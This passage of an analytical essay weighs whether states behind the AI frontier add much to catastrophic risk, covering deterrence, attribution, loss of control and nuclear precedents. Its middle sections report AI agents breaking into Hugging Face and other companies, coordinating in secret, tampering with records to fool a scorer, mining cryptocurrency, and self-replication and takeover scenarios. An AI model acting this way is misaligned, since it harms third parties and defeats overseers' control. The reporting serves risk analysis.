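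In November Israel warned Washington that Iran was considering chemical attacks on its neighbours. American officials largely agreed that Iran was developing the weapons but disagreed about whether its leaders would ever use them, according to Outlook India's *Iran's Chemical Weapons Threat*, which relays a New York Times report. Some suspected Israel of trying to restart the bombing. *Iran has no chemical capability threatening Israel, defense official says* (Yehoshua, 2026) reported a less alarmed view from within Israel's defence establishment. Dana Stroul, a former Pentagon official, said in Ynetnews' *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons* that Iran had held the components for more than two decades without using them, but that a threat to its existence could change that. One current and one former Iranian official told the New York Times that Tehran would use such weapons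 only after a nuclear attack, Sky News Arabia reports. Iran officially denies having any chemical weapons.

Iran's cyberattacks were also milder than many expected. The most damaging known attack hit Stryker, an American medical technology company, on 11 March. It wiped nearly 80,000 devices, according to The Cipher Brief, far fewer than the 200,000 systems the attackers claimed. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* attributes the low level of activity mostly to a lack of means. Air strikes may have destroyed equipment and killed commanders, a shutdown had cut the country's internet traffic to 1 percent of normal, and a sophisticated destructive attack takes months to prepare, whereas a missile is ready to fire. A capable AI model could shorten that preparation, so a government in the same position in a few years might have more options. SentinelOne's *Iran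 War Cyber Threat Landscape* adds that Iranian hackers hold access to networks in reserve until the political benefits of an attack outweigh its downsides.

The war also raised doubts about who controlled Iran's forces. After attacks on Oman, which had mediated between Tehran and Washington, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that was "not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said military units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. The Middle East Forum doubts this, because the first day's fire at the Emirates was too large and well coordinated to come from isolated units. Araghchi had an obvious reason to disown the attacks, but CSIS also describes Iranian command as decentralised, and a government that expects its enemies to kill its leaders has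 good reason to delegate authority in advance. Doing so helps the regime survive and makes it harder for anyone to call off an attack.

Deterrence also works only if a ruler expects to avoid punishment by not attacking. The bombing of Iran began two days after American and Iranian negotiators met for talks that the Omani mediators called productive. Other governments may conclude that restraint won't protect them and that they need a weapon frightening enough to prevent such a war.

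The Iranian case is encouraging but limited evidence about AI. The government lost its leader and still did not use every weapon it might have had. However, it kept its institutions and soon had reason to think it would survive, and nobody has shown that it had an AI-enabled weapon capable of mass killing.

### Tracing an attack to its source

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a ruler couldn't count on avoiding retaliation by giving a weapon to terrorists, because the attack wouldn't stay anonymous. They accept that the strategy would make sense if it did. They used data on a decade of terrorist attacks to see how often investigators identified the group responsible. The Belfer Center's summary of their work, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives the rate as 73 percent for attacks with many casualties and 97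 percent for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

The next step, linking the group to the state behind it, rests on argument rather than those data. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Retaliation may not require certainty. In a passage quoted by The Wilson Quarterly, Lieber and Press ask whether lingering doubts would really stop Israel from retaliating against Iran if Hezbollah set off a nuclear bomb in Israel.

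Their critics mostly accept that a deliberate handover is unlikely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) says that this doesn't remove the danger. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* points out that terrorists could also get a weapon through a government's negligence, and counts nine states with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks.

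The argument is much weaker for AI. Nuclear material is scarce and hard to make, so investigators would start with a short list of suspects. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a group needs no sponsor to get one. A biological attack might not even look like an attack. Years after Covid-19 appeared, American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

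Cyberattacks are easier to trace, but tracing them takes time. The American and British governments took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the 2017 WannaCry attack, and nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya, which struck the same year. Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code made to look North Korean, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. If a state retaliates on suspicion alone, false clues like these could lead it to start a war with the wrong country.

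AI makes attackers harder to identify in some ways and easier in others. Investigators look for language mistakes, reused code and regular working hours, but a model can write fluently, rewrite code and run at any hour. However, a group that uses a closed model leaves records with the developer, which is how Anthropic could describe the Chinese campaign of 2025 in such detail. Running an open model on its own machines avoids leaving those records, though the group still needs servers, money and a way into the target.

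So far, using AI has not hidden the attackers in Iran's case. SentinelOne judged that AI probably helped write at least one of the data-wiping scripts used by Handala, the group that attacked Stryker, but analysts still link the group to Tehran. They are less sure which part of the government is behind it. The Cipher Brief points to the Revolutionary Guards, and CSIS to the intelligence ministry. The link to Tehran is precise enough for retaliation against a state, but the attacks also came during an open war, when the motive was plain.

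### Accidents, thefts and misjudged operations

Deterrence gives a ruler a reason not to order an attack, but it can't prevent harm that nobody ordered or harm from an operation that goes further than planned.

WannaCry and NotPetya probably both went further than their makers planned. WannaCry demanded a ransom but raised only around $140,000, and its makers had no good way to match payments to victims. It stopped spreading after a British researcher registered a web address he found in its code, which happened to work as an off switch. The NotPetya attackers hid their program in an update to accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. Firms with an office in Ukraine then spread it through their networks around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The Kremlin may have accepted some of this damage in advance, but it is hard to see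 what Russia gained from infections in its own companies.

The punishment was also mild. The United States imposed sanctions and charged three North Koreans and six Russians, none of whom has stood trial. A government that looks at these cases will expect to survive an operation that does billions of dollars of damage, and may take more risks with the next one. If it uses AI agents that choose their own targets, it will be less able to predict how far the attack will spread.

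Both programs relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017, and North Korea and Russia had both used it before the end of June. American deterrence did not help, because the thieves were anonymous and the agency had created the tool itself.

Insiders are a similar problem. In 2001 someone posted anthrax letters to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, even though investigators could question anyone they liked on American soil. Ivins killed himself before he could face trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

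Several of these failures happened in superpowers, and premise 3 applies equally to superpowers. American and Chinese leaders also want to survive and expect retaliation. If that makes Iran and North Korea unlikely to cause a catastrophe deliberately, it makes the United States and China unlikely to do so too, and most of the remaining risk from all four comes from accidents, thefts and misjudgements. Premise 3 is therefore no reason to treat the followers as marginal and the leaders as central.

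In one respect, deterrence works worst against the strongest states. The United States and Israel could bomb Iran for months because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The leaders of Russia, China and the United States know that nobody could punish their countries in that way without risking a nuclear war.

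## Whether loss of control is confined to frontier developers

Deterrence can't restrain an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. The two-power argument addresses this danger in premise 4, which is that loss of control can begin only at the frontier. If so, a loss of control elsewhere might harm a country such as Russia or Iran, but that country's own weaker systems could not start one.

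### How a system comes to pursue the wrong goal

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something its makers did not intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that such a system can cause harm even if everyone involved means well. Misalignment often arises in training, when a developer rewards a model for good results and the model learns whatever behaviour earns the reward. In an early case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Newer models also find unintended ways to earn rewards, and their methods are more elaborate. During one OpenAI training run in 2026, agents whose tools were missing or broken learned to exploit weaknesses in their computing environment and sometimes earned rewards for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*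 (2026).

Developers have two kinds of protection, alignment and control. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda by scientists from the United States, China and other countries, defines alignment as making an AI's behaviour, goals and values match what was intended. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when necessary, so good control can limit the harm from a misaligned system.

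### The case for confinement

To cause a lasting loss of control, a system would have to overcome every attempt to stop it, including server shutdowns, software repairs and, in the extreme, armed force. Only an extremely capable system could do that. Such systems will exist first inside a few companies, months before anyone else has equally capable ones, so if one escapes, it will probably be from one of those companies. A weaker system that escaped later in another country would face stronger systems that people still controlled. These could fix the software flaws it exploited, hunt for its copies and outnumber it, since American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

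*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a route to AI takeover that fits this picture. Cotra works at METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden, lasting operation on an AI company's own computers. They then bring each new, more capable model into it, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over the development of future systems. By then governments and armies may depend on the company's AI. In August 2026 she thought frontier agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. A model in a follower state would gain less from this route, because the developer it took over would not be building the world's best systems.

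The case for confinement needs three conditions to hold:

- The leaders keep control of their own systems.
- People use those systems for defence, wherever the danger arises.
- The lag is long enough to build the defences before followers reach the dangerous level.

Premise 4 faces a difficulty because the leaders need to keep control. If they lose control at the dangerous level, the catastrophe begins at the frontier, but nobody can then rely on their systems to contain anyone else's. If they keep control, the remaining risk at that level lies with the followers. The frontier is still a source of danger, because the leaders face new risks as they move on to more capable systems, but it is the only source if, and only if, the defences against everyone else are good.

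### Danger at a fixed level

Proponents of the reply argue that the ability to escape oversight is a fixed capability. If so, followers will reach it later than frontier developers, and more of them will do so. Some may have weaker safeguards because they removed the ones that came with a downloaded model or have few people who know how to monitor it.

Followers can, however, learn from the leaders' mistakes. Song and colleagues argue that developers can share some safety advances without losing much of their competitive edge, and compare this with Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. A careful follower could use published methods to run a model more safely than its first developer did. A dictator also has good reason to fear a system that doesn't obey. But downloading a model provides its abilities without these safety benefits, which depend on someone in each country making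 the effort.

A leader's defensive systems also protect only the networks they can reach. Neither Russia nor North Korea would let an American model monitor its military command network. If an AI system inside such a network acted against its operators' wishes, no stronger AI would be there to stop it. It could do catastrophic harm by starting a war, without having to overpower the rest of the world.

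### A follower 4 to 7 months behind

Suppose a leading company finishes a model on 1 January that can escape ordinary oversight and spread to other machines. The company releases it on 1 March, and an open-weight model matches it 4 to 7 months later, the lag British testers measured for cyber abilities. Followers would first have a model this dangerous between July and October, six to nine months after the original existed. This is longer than the measured lag, which runs from one release to the next and leaves out the time a model spends inside the company before release, here two months.

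Suppose, using invented figures, that twenty followers now run the open model. Each has an independent 1 percent chance of its agents escaping control over the next year in a way that would be catastrophic if nothing stopped them. The leaders had a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe at the same level.

| Share of escapes that defences stop | Chance of a catastrophe from the followers |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
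| 50% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1.0% |

In the prepared case, the leaders have spent the intervening months using their model to find and repair software flaws, and data centre operators have learned to recognise unauthorised copies. If these defences stop 95 percent of escapes, the followers add half as much risk as the leaders did. In the unprepared case, the leaders have used their model for other work, or customers have not installed the repairs. The followers' risk is nine times the leaders'. The two risks are equal when the defences stop about 90 percent of escapes.

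The leaders will also have better models by then, though perhaps not much better ones. If each year a leader's budget triples, chips perform 1.41 times as many operations per dollar and algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows nearly 13-fold a year, or 2.3- to 4.4-fold in 4 to 7 months. The leaders' larger number of chips may matter more, since it lets them run many more copies of their models, but these copies help only if someone has set them to work on defence.

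### Copying and surviving without human help

An escaped system needs computers to run on and a way to pay for them or seize them. *RepliBench* (2025), from Britain's AISI, tests whether a model can obtain money and computing power, copy its weights out of a secure system, start the copy elsewhere and keep it running. It has 65 tasks in 20 groups. With ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long periods. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

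In December 2025 AISI reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent. The tests cover separate skills in simplified settings, where nobody tries to find the copy or shut it down. A model that passes most of the tests might still fail to combine those skills in the real world.

Self-replication seems to require a fixed level of capability. The open model GLM-5.2 roughly matches a leading closed model from December 2025 overall, so models that anyone can download probably already have some of the skills needed for self-replication.

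METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers what a population of AI agents might do without human control. The agents could earn money, for instance through online fraud, and spend it on chips to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to the population reaching thousands or millions of agents, each roughly as capable as a human worker, and thought the authorities might struggle to shut it down if it ran at many hidden sites.

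To escape, a closed model would have to get its weights out of the company, a major obstacle that an open-weight model doesn't face. Escaped copies are also hard to police because a data centre can't easily tell whether a person or an AI agent has rented a machine. But rogue copies would have to compete with human criminals for income and with rich companies for chips, and stronger models could help banks block their fraud. METR's scenario therefore shows how a weaker system could survive for some time, but not that it could overpower human defences.

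### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined the attack.

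No person had told the agents to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

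The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September that its models might have affected their systems. Some of the agents had used public wiki pages to leave messages for one another.

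Three other companies have acknowledged smaller cases:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had reached the real systems of three organisations or tried to. It later found a fourth incident. One model downloaded a business's user data and deleted records, and another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.
- Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Google says it stopped by itself each time.
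- A Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service and made changes to another company's internal systems.

A United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper's conference that significant events of this kind were already happening. The OpenAI case fits the panel's description for a few days, because the company had not noticed what the agents were doing and so could hardly restrain them. It was not a catastrophic loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the test runs once it understood what was happening.

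These incidents give premise 4 some support. All four companies are American frontier developers, and the Hugging Face agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Agents using the open model Kimi K3 would probably have much more difficulty with such a break-in, since Kimi K3 is far behind the leading models at building exploits.

But the incidents also count against the assumption that leading developers can control their own systems. An OpenAI agent first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and a team there saw signs of it within days. In early July the security staff closed one route without understanding the wider problem, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Although OpenAI was investigating its own computers, it did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, eight weeks after the first access. That delay is a large part of a lag of 4 to 7 months.

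Frontier developers can use their models to protect others, but they had not arranged to do so when Hugging Face needed help. The safety filters of closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests, so it had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved security professionals. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, OpenAI says the model found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Google Chrome, and Google repaired them.

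The July attack also does not seem to have depended on abilities that only one company could produce. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, and blames the attack on features of the model's training, impossible tasks and reduced safeguards. It expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The number of agents would not limit such an event to frontier developers either. Even if each of the 700 attacking agents had needed its own eight H100s, they would have used 5,600 chips, and in practice many agents can share one copy of a model.

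### Who tests, who looks and who tells

Four companies reported these incidents, but others may have had them too. OpenAI and Anthropic ran demanding tests, kept detailed records and searched those records. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). That search missed the fourth incident, from January. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A developer that kept no transcripts would have found none of the four incidents.

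Companies also differ in what they tell the public. Google saw no need to disclose its cases because they had caused no harm, and it did not count them as misalignment, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. Meta also confirmed its case after a press report.

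The cases at the four companies are not fully independent. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that tests by one outside firm, Irregular, led to breaches at all four, though the Hugging Face attack was a separate event. Irregular had mistakenly left its test environments connected to the internet. These companies therefore had incidents partly because they were Irregular's customers. A developer that never paid for such tests could not have had this accident, but its models might behave no better.

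The lack of published incidents at other developers is weak evidence that they have had none. Suppose a leading developer and a lagging one each have ten incidents. Each incident has a one in two chance of being found and published at the leader, but only a one in fifty chance at the lagging developer. The public would hear of about five incidents at the leader, and there would be an 82 percent chance that it heard of none at the lagging developer.

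At least one case comes from outside the four companies. According to Hindustan Times, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open connections to outside servers without permission. ROME builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, which Russian developers also use. China is a frontier state, so the case does not come from a follower state. But ROME was not among the most capable systems of its time, which shows that the tendency to break rules is not limited to those systems. Capability has much more effect on whether a system can do serious damage when it breaks rules than on whether it breaks them.

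Counts of incidents have similar gaps. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, the highest rate so far. Its observatory relies on posts by users of the social network X, according to the Russian magazine Profil. It therefore mainly covers products those users discuss, and would have no information about an agent inside an Iranian ministry. Most of the more than 1,600 incidents it recorded in 2026 were far from catastrophic.

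OpenAI has begun to publish misalignment reports under a regular procedure, starting with six in September. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. METR wants all developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If developers outside the United States did the same, it might become possible to compare incidents at frontier developers with those at developers behind the frontier.

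### Safety practice behind the frontier

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on their preparations for extreme risks. It considers their safety strategies, internal monitoring, technical research and support for outside safety work. Grey and Segerie reproduce its grades for summer 2025:

| Developer | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | 1.0 |
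| Google DeepMind | D− | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | F | 0.67 |
| Meta | F | 0.33 |
| xAI | F | 0.23 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 |

The two Chinese companies, which trailed the American leaders, scored zero. This fits the worry that companies behind the frontier take less care. But the best grade was a D, so the leaders did poorly too, and xAI and Meta scored much closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic. The grades are also more than a year old, and a company that does safety work without publishing it may score lower than it deserves.

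The index provides little evidence about followers outside China. It does not grade Yandex, Sberbank or any developer in Iran or North Korea. It also grades developers, but the safety of a downloaded model depends largely on whoever runs it.

Good monitoring also requires compute. After the July attack, OpenAI said it would spend significantly more on systems that read its agents' written reasoning and step in when something looks wrong. A country with few chips would have to take that compute away from the agents' work, so it might monitor less or let fewer agents act on their own. Having fewer agents would reduce the danger, but might not offset the added danger from poor monitoring.

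### Doubts about the whole category

Many people doubt that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe anywhere. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* attributes the incidents to giving a program a goal without adequate limits. It compares such an agent to a navigation app that sends a driver across a playground because that is the shortest route to the airport. Testers often remove the usual safeguards on purpose, while ordinary business products may require a person to approve important actions. The investigators' findings give this view some support. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tampered with records mostly to fool an automatic scorer.

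Readers of Cotra's essay raised further doubts. One asked why OpenAI had not used machines with no internet connection. Another listed ways in which AI might seize power, from robot armies to biological weapons, and thought most would not be available within six months. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that the sudden agreement among rival company heads on slowing AI development has met with scepticism. Their motives are open to suspicion because a company may benefit if the public thinks its products are extremely powerful, or if new rules burden smaller competitors.

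Others closer to the work are more worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, and says the company is not clearly on track to solve alignment for systems far beyond human ability. His figure is a personal judgement, and the incidents cannot confirm it. They show that agents can cooperate for days towards an end that no person chose, but not that agents could keep going after people had noticed them and were determined to stop them.

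If the sceptics are right about catastrophe, loss of control is a minor danger at the frontier too, so premise 4 gives no reason to concentrate on the leaders. Their explanation of the incidents also implies that smaller accidents can happen wherever people give capable agents poorly chosen goals and too much access. *AI gone wild* finds precautions such as human approval and an off switch reassuring, but operators can leave them out.

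## Superpowers and new nuclear states as sources of nuclear risk

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so writers on AI often use nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union led from the start, and other states followed with much smaller arsenals. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, probably built its first a few years later. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. If these last four states add little to the danger of nuclear war, that would be some reason to think that states far from the AI frontier add little to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

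### Who holds the warheads

In January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. The United States and Russia held 83 percent of these, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the institute's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Their share is almost 86 percent if retired warheads are included.

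China has an estimated 620 warheads, France 290, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. The last four, which are the newest nuclear states, together hold about 5 percent of the world's stockpile, and North Korea alone holds 0.6 percent. These percentages may become less reliable because New START, the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

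Nuclear warheads are about as concentrated among states as AI chips. But a state's share of the world's warheads doesn't measure how many people it could kill, even with a small arsenal.

### Famine after a regional war

In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated how many people would starve after nuclear wars of different sizes. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that even the smallest of these wars, between India and Pakistan, could cut global calorie production by 7 percent over five years.

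The famine begins when bombs set cities on fire. The fires carry soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and the soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. The team ran a climate model for several amounts of soot, then used the results in models of four staple crops and ocean fish. It then added up the food each country would have in the second year after the war, once people had eaten the stored food.

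| War | Weapons on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
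| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons. A war with 250 such bombs would use less than 1 percent of the explosive power of the American–Russian war, but would leave about a sixth as many people without food. Deaths differ much less than explosive power does, probably because the first bombs hit the most crowded cities and later ones hit places with less to burn.

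Most of the hunger would be far from the battlefield, because the cooling would be worst in the north. In the largest war between India and Pakistan, available calories would fall by 16 to 18 percent in those two countries, not counting the destruction from the bombs. They would fall by 79 percent in the United States, 82 percent in China and 89 percent in Russia.

Xia acknowledges that the study makes many simplifying assumptions about the food system. The most important is that countries stop trading food. The study also assumes that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to live on and gives everyone else nothing. If the whole world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the livestock grain, there would be enough for everyone even after the war with 500 bombs. The study leaves out greenhouses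 and hardier crops, which would save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths.

Scientists disagree more sharply about how much soot would rise high enough to cool the planet. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war with 100 small bombs and found that too little would do so to cause much cooling. Critics replied that the researchers had modelled an American suburb, which has less to burn than the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city. The largest regional scenario is also doubtful because it requires 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each, whereas India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads and have never tested one that powerful.

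These doubts have little effect on estimates of direct deaths. A hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs would kill an estimated 27 million people even without a famine, and the two countries have more than 300 warheads between them. The superpowers could do far more harm, but a war between two newer nuclear states could still be a catastrophe.

### False alarms between the superpowers

The Soviet Union and the United States never fought an open war with each other, but they came close to using nuclear weapons several times.

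On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar stations, which had detected nothing.

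On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. On 25 January 1995, after the Cold War had ended, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before it became clear that the rocket was no threat. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crew never got the message.

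People disagree about how close any of these events came to causing a war. The account of B-59 depends largely on memories recorded decades later. Petrov could pass on a warning but not order a launch, so his superiors might still have caught the mistake.

In the three later cases, the danger came from faulty or misread warnings rather than a wish to fight. A false alarm is most dangerous when a country may launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The two governments justify the high alert partly by the threat from missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. One such missile could destroy up to ten enemy silos and the warheads in them, so each side has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

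### India and Pakistan since 1998

The main danger between India and Pakistan has come from real fighting. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers seized mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back in a war that probably killed about a thousand soldiers, but kept its aircraft on its own side. In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and nearly a million troops faced each other across the border for much of 2002.

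In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India bombed a site inside Pakistan, and Pakistan responded with air strikes and captured an Indian pilot, whom it released within days. The two countries fought again in May 2025, after 26 people, mostly tourists, were killed in Indian Kashmir. Kristensen and Korda call this clash the most significant armed conflict between the two countries in decades. India struck air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles, and Pakistan could have mistaken the strikes for an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, but Kristensen and Korda still see a serious risk of sudden escalation.

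India also had an accident in March 2022, when it fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

It is hard to say whether the two superpowers or India and Pakistan have been the more dangerous pair. The superpowers never went to war with each other, while India and Pakistan did so within about a year of testing nuclear weapons. But India and Pakistan had already fought three wars without nuclear weapons. The superpowers had more known false alarms, partly because American records and retired Soviet officers eventually revealed them. India and Pakistan have published much less about their nuclear forces.

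Analysts have long assumed that India, unlike the superpowers, keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so a false alarm could not lead to a launch within minutes. That may be changing, as India now puts some missiles in sealed canisters and may have a few warheads on a submarine. It has also fielded a missile that can carry several warheads, and Pakistan and North Korea are working on their own. The new nuclear states are therefore acquiring some of the features that made false alarms so dangerous for the superpowers.

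### Waltz, Sagan and Mueller

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued from 1981 on that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. Governments often start wars because they misjudge who will win or how much the war will cost. Waltz thought nuclear weapons make that mistake much harder to make, because a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. A new nuclear state therefore doesn't need a large arsenal, only one that its enemies can't be sure of destroying. Premise 3 of the two-power argument requires only that a new holder be deterred from using its weapon. Waltz also expected its rivals to become more cautious.

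Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book they wrote together, replied that organisations, not perfectly rational rulers, look after nuclear weapons. Officers follow routines, hide mistakes and may favour striking first. In Sagan's view, deterrence between two nuclear states has three requirements:

- The state that is ahead does not attack while its rival is still building its first weapons.
- Both sides build forces that can survive a first strike.
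- Neither side uses a weapon by accident or without authority.

He expected new nuclear states to find these requirements harder to meet. Many have armed forces that civilians barely control, little money for safety devices, and an enemy only minutes away by missile.

Much of Sagan's evidence about accidents came from the United States. If a rich country with long experience had so many close calls, a poorer one may well have more. Waltz answered that small arsenals are easier to look after, and that none of the American accidents had caused a nuclear explosion. Sagan also thought the Kargil war showed that Pakistan's army could start a war with little civilian oversight, relying on nuclear weapons for protection, while Waltz thought it showed that nuclear weapons had kept the war small.

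John Mueller, another political scientist, thinks both sides exaggerate the bomb's importance. He argues that the major powers would probably have avoided another world war without it, and that new nuclear states have found little use for it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Mueller adds that efforts to stop proliferation can do more harm than proliferation itself. His main example is Iraq, where sanctions and then the 2003 invasion, both largely aimed at weapons of mass destruction, led to a great many deaths.

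Mueller is right that past predictions of how many states would get nuclear weapons were too high. But the number may have stayed low partly because of the efforts he criticises, including treaties, inspections and American promises to defend countries such as Japan and South Korea. If so, the low number doesn't show that further spread would be harmless.

### What the statistics can show

Researchers have tried to settle the debate with data on conflicts between pairs of states. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons are not significantly less likely to go to war. Earlier work had implied that they were about 2.7 million times less likely, a figure too large for data on a few dozen pairs of nuclear states to support. Wars between such states have been so rare that a small change in method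 can change the result greatly. For the same reason, Bell and Miller's finding doesn't rule out the possibility that nuclear weapons make war between these states less likely.

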